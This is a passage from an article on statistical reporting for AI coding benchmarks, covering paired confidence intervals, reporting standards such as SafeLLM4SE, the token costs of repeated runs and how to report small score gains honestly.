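| Fable 5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex | 0.6 | −2.6 to 3.8 | −4.1 to 5.3 |
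| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, both in Terminus-2 | 2.5 | −0.8 to 5.8 | −2.5 to 7.5 |
| Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, both in Claude Code | 4.9 | 1.4 to 8.4 | −0.1 to 9.9 |

The first row suggests that neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.5 is ahead by much more than five points. It doesn't establish that Fable 5 would win again on the same tasks, or that the two are equally good. Each model ran in its own company's scaffold, so the row compares two products rather than the models alone. In the last row, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is significant for these 89 tasks but just short of significance when generalized to other tasks.

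Error bars can clearly show that a ranking is uncertain. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) lists three models at 41.5, 41.3 and 40.8, each with an error bar of more than 6 points on either side. Fable 5's lead over the runner-up, 65.5 to 45.3, is much larger than the uncertainty in either score.

Error bars for random variation don't account for differences between evaluators' setups. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2, two points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. Another list for the same benchmark version, on the page with the archived Terminal-Bench scores, ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 60.9.

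A single error bar per model doesn't work for every comparison, because the standard error of the difference between two models' scores depends on how similar their results are. Wang therefore suggests that leaderboards calculate the noise for every pair of models.

### What each remedy requires

Several proposals would give readers better information, but they ask for different things from the evaluator.

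| Proposal | What the evaluator has to provide | What readers get |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's recommendations | Task-by-task results for both models, and which tasks are related | The gap, its paired standard error and the correlation between the models |
| SafeLLM4SE | Repeated runs of the whole benchmark and a full description of the setup | Average scores, their variation between runs and an interval for the gap |
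| evalci | A table with one row per task and model | An interval and a test for any pair in the table |
| Release of task-level results | A public file of passes and failures | The means to test any pair themselves |

Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes a minimum reporting standard and software that applies it. Under this standard, evaluators report nine kinds of information, including the number of runs, the exact model version, the prompts, the date and the number of tokens used. They start with a minimum number of runs and add more until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the token budget runs out. Because they stop based on the interval's width and not the p-value, they are not simply waiting for a significant result.

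Ortin compared Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, with the temperature set to 2.0 to make the variation easy to see. Ortin ran each model at least 30 times, aiming for an interval with a total width of at most one point.

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Runs needed | 30 | 67 |
| Average score | 93.4 | 82.4 |
| Standard deviation of runs | 1.1 | 2.0 |

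Gemini's lead was 11.0 points, with a 95% interval from 10.3 to 11.6. Ortin states that this interval reflects only the variation between repeated runs on the same 164 tasks. Under the same assumption as before, including data noise would widen it to roughly 8.7 to 13.3. The lead would still be statistically significant, but a two-point lead could easily lose its significance.

SafeLLM4SE also calls for an effect size. For independent runs, this is Cliff's δ, the probability that a run of B scores higher than a run of A minus the probability of the reverse. By convention, values above about 0.47 are large. If two models truly differ by two points and their runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, δ is about 0.65, which counts as large only because the runs vary so little. Ortin warns that such thresholds do not define practical importance. For a benchmark score, the gap in points is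 easier to interpret.

The Python library evalci, by Chandrahas, takes a table of tasks, models and scores and returns the gap between models' scores, a confidence interval and a p-value in one line. It can also load the output of two widely used evaluation programs. It cannot correct for differences in setup, and it can run a paired test only if the results for each task are available.

Small improvements are often reported without task-level results. Chandrahas compared nine models on MMLU but had only the totals Meta had published, and so had to use an unpaired test. A paired test, which needs task-level results, would probably have shown more of the gaps to be significant.

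SWE-bench publishes which tasks each submission solved, so Liu and colleagues could analyze 254 submissions without running any models. But ten submissions to one part of the benchmark listed only the number of solved tasks, which made a paired test impossible. On SWE-bench Verified, only 61 of 134 submissions had a single usable label for the model, and some submissions used different names for the same model. Liu and colleagues recommend recording the model, the scaffold and their versions in a standard format, as well as the number of attempts and missing results.

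Of these proposals, releasing task-level results seems to offer the most benefit for the least effort. Evaluators already have the data, and readers can use it to compare a new model with old ones without rerunning the old ones. Maintainers of private benchmarks could publish passes and failures under anonymous task numbers.

### The cost of repeated runs

Repeated runs take far more tokens on agent benchmarks than on benchmarks of short functions. In Ortin's example, 30 runs of Gemini on HumanEval used 2.5 million tokens, or about 85,000 per run. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for 120 runs of SWE-bench Verified, or about 213 million per run, 2,500 times as many.

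Nine runs of each of two agents are enough to detect a true two-point gap on the same 500 tasks, and would use about 3.8 billion tokens at that rate. Detecting a one-point gap would take 36 runs of each and about 15 billion tokens. At the $3.31 per attempt that Srinivasan and Menzies paid, the two comparisons would cost about $30,000 and $119,000. Some newer tests cost more per task. Vals AI spent $1,481 to evaluate Claude Fable 5.1 on five tasks in AI research.

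Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for university groups, including their own, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run. Their argument is plausible for a company choosing a model for thousands of programmers, but a small research group with one promising idea may do better with a single run and an accurate confidence interval.

### Whether to publish small gains

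Small gains are worth publishing because they can add up. If ten changes to a model each raise its true score by one point and their effects don't overlap, together they raise it by ten points. Testing each change on 500 tasks would probably not show a statistically significant gain for any of them, so a rule against publishing non-significant gains would hide most of this progress.

Later studies can also pool small gains if each paper reports the gap and its standard error. With one run per model on 500 tasks and scores around 70, detecting a true one-point gain with 80% power would take about 33 such studies. Each would need a different set of tasks, because studies of the same 500 tasks would share the same data noise. The pool would also have to include non-significant results, because an estimate based only on significant gains would be much too high.

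None of this justifies claiming that the new model is better. Suppose half of a laboratory's changes raise the true score by one point and the other half lower it by one. The laboratory tests each change with one run on 500 tasks and keeps it if the score rises. About 69% of the changes it keeps are real improvements, so it makes progress on average. But their measured gains average 1.8 points, while their true gains average less than 0.4. If the laboratory added up ten measured gains, it would report 18 points of progress when the true figure was about four.

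Bjarnason and colleagues warn that papers claiming small improvements can steer research in the wrong direction. In their example, an increase from 31% to 33% in a single run may be due only to luck.

A fixed p-value cutoff is a crude way to decide which claims to allow. Suppose models A and B disagree on 60 of 500 tasks. If B wins 38 of these and A wins 22, the exact p-value is 0.052. If one of A's wins went to B instead, the p-value would be 0.027. B's lead would grow only from 3.2 to 3.6 points, and the evidence would hardly change. But a paper that follows the 0.05 rule would report "no significant difference" in the first case and a better model in the second.

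A significance cutoff also doesn't account for how much is at stake in a decision. A customer deciding between two models with the same price, speed and risks loses nothing by choosing the one with the higher score, even if the p-value is 0.4. A company that would have to retrain its staff and rewrite its tools to switch models needs stronger evidence and probably a larger difference in scores.

A cutoff chosen in advance prevents researchers from lowering their standard after they see a result they like. Without cutoffs, it would be easier to call any lead an improvement. A reasonable compromise is to publish every planned comparison with its interval, whatever the p-value, and to call a model better only if the result meets a standard set beforehand. Ortin similarly asks for the difference, interval, test, p-value, significance level and effect size together, and does not reduce them to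 a single rule for picking a winner.

### A model report

All of this fits into a short paragraph. The following example uses invented results for two models with five runs each:

> On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, model B scored 72.0 and model A scored 70.0, a difference of 2.0 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 4.4; paired permutation test on task averages, p = 0.10). Each score is the average of five complete runs, and the interval accounts for variation between runs and between tasks, but not for the similarity of tasks from the same repository. Both models used the same scaffold version, with high reasoning effort, 8 GB of memory and a one-hour limit per task. Timeouts counted as failures. The evaluators chose this comparison and the number of runs in advance and published the result of every attempt. The data favor model B but are also compatible with no difference, so they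 do not establish that it is better.
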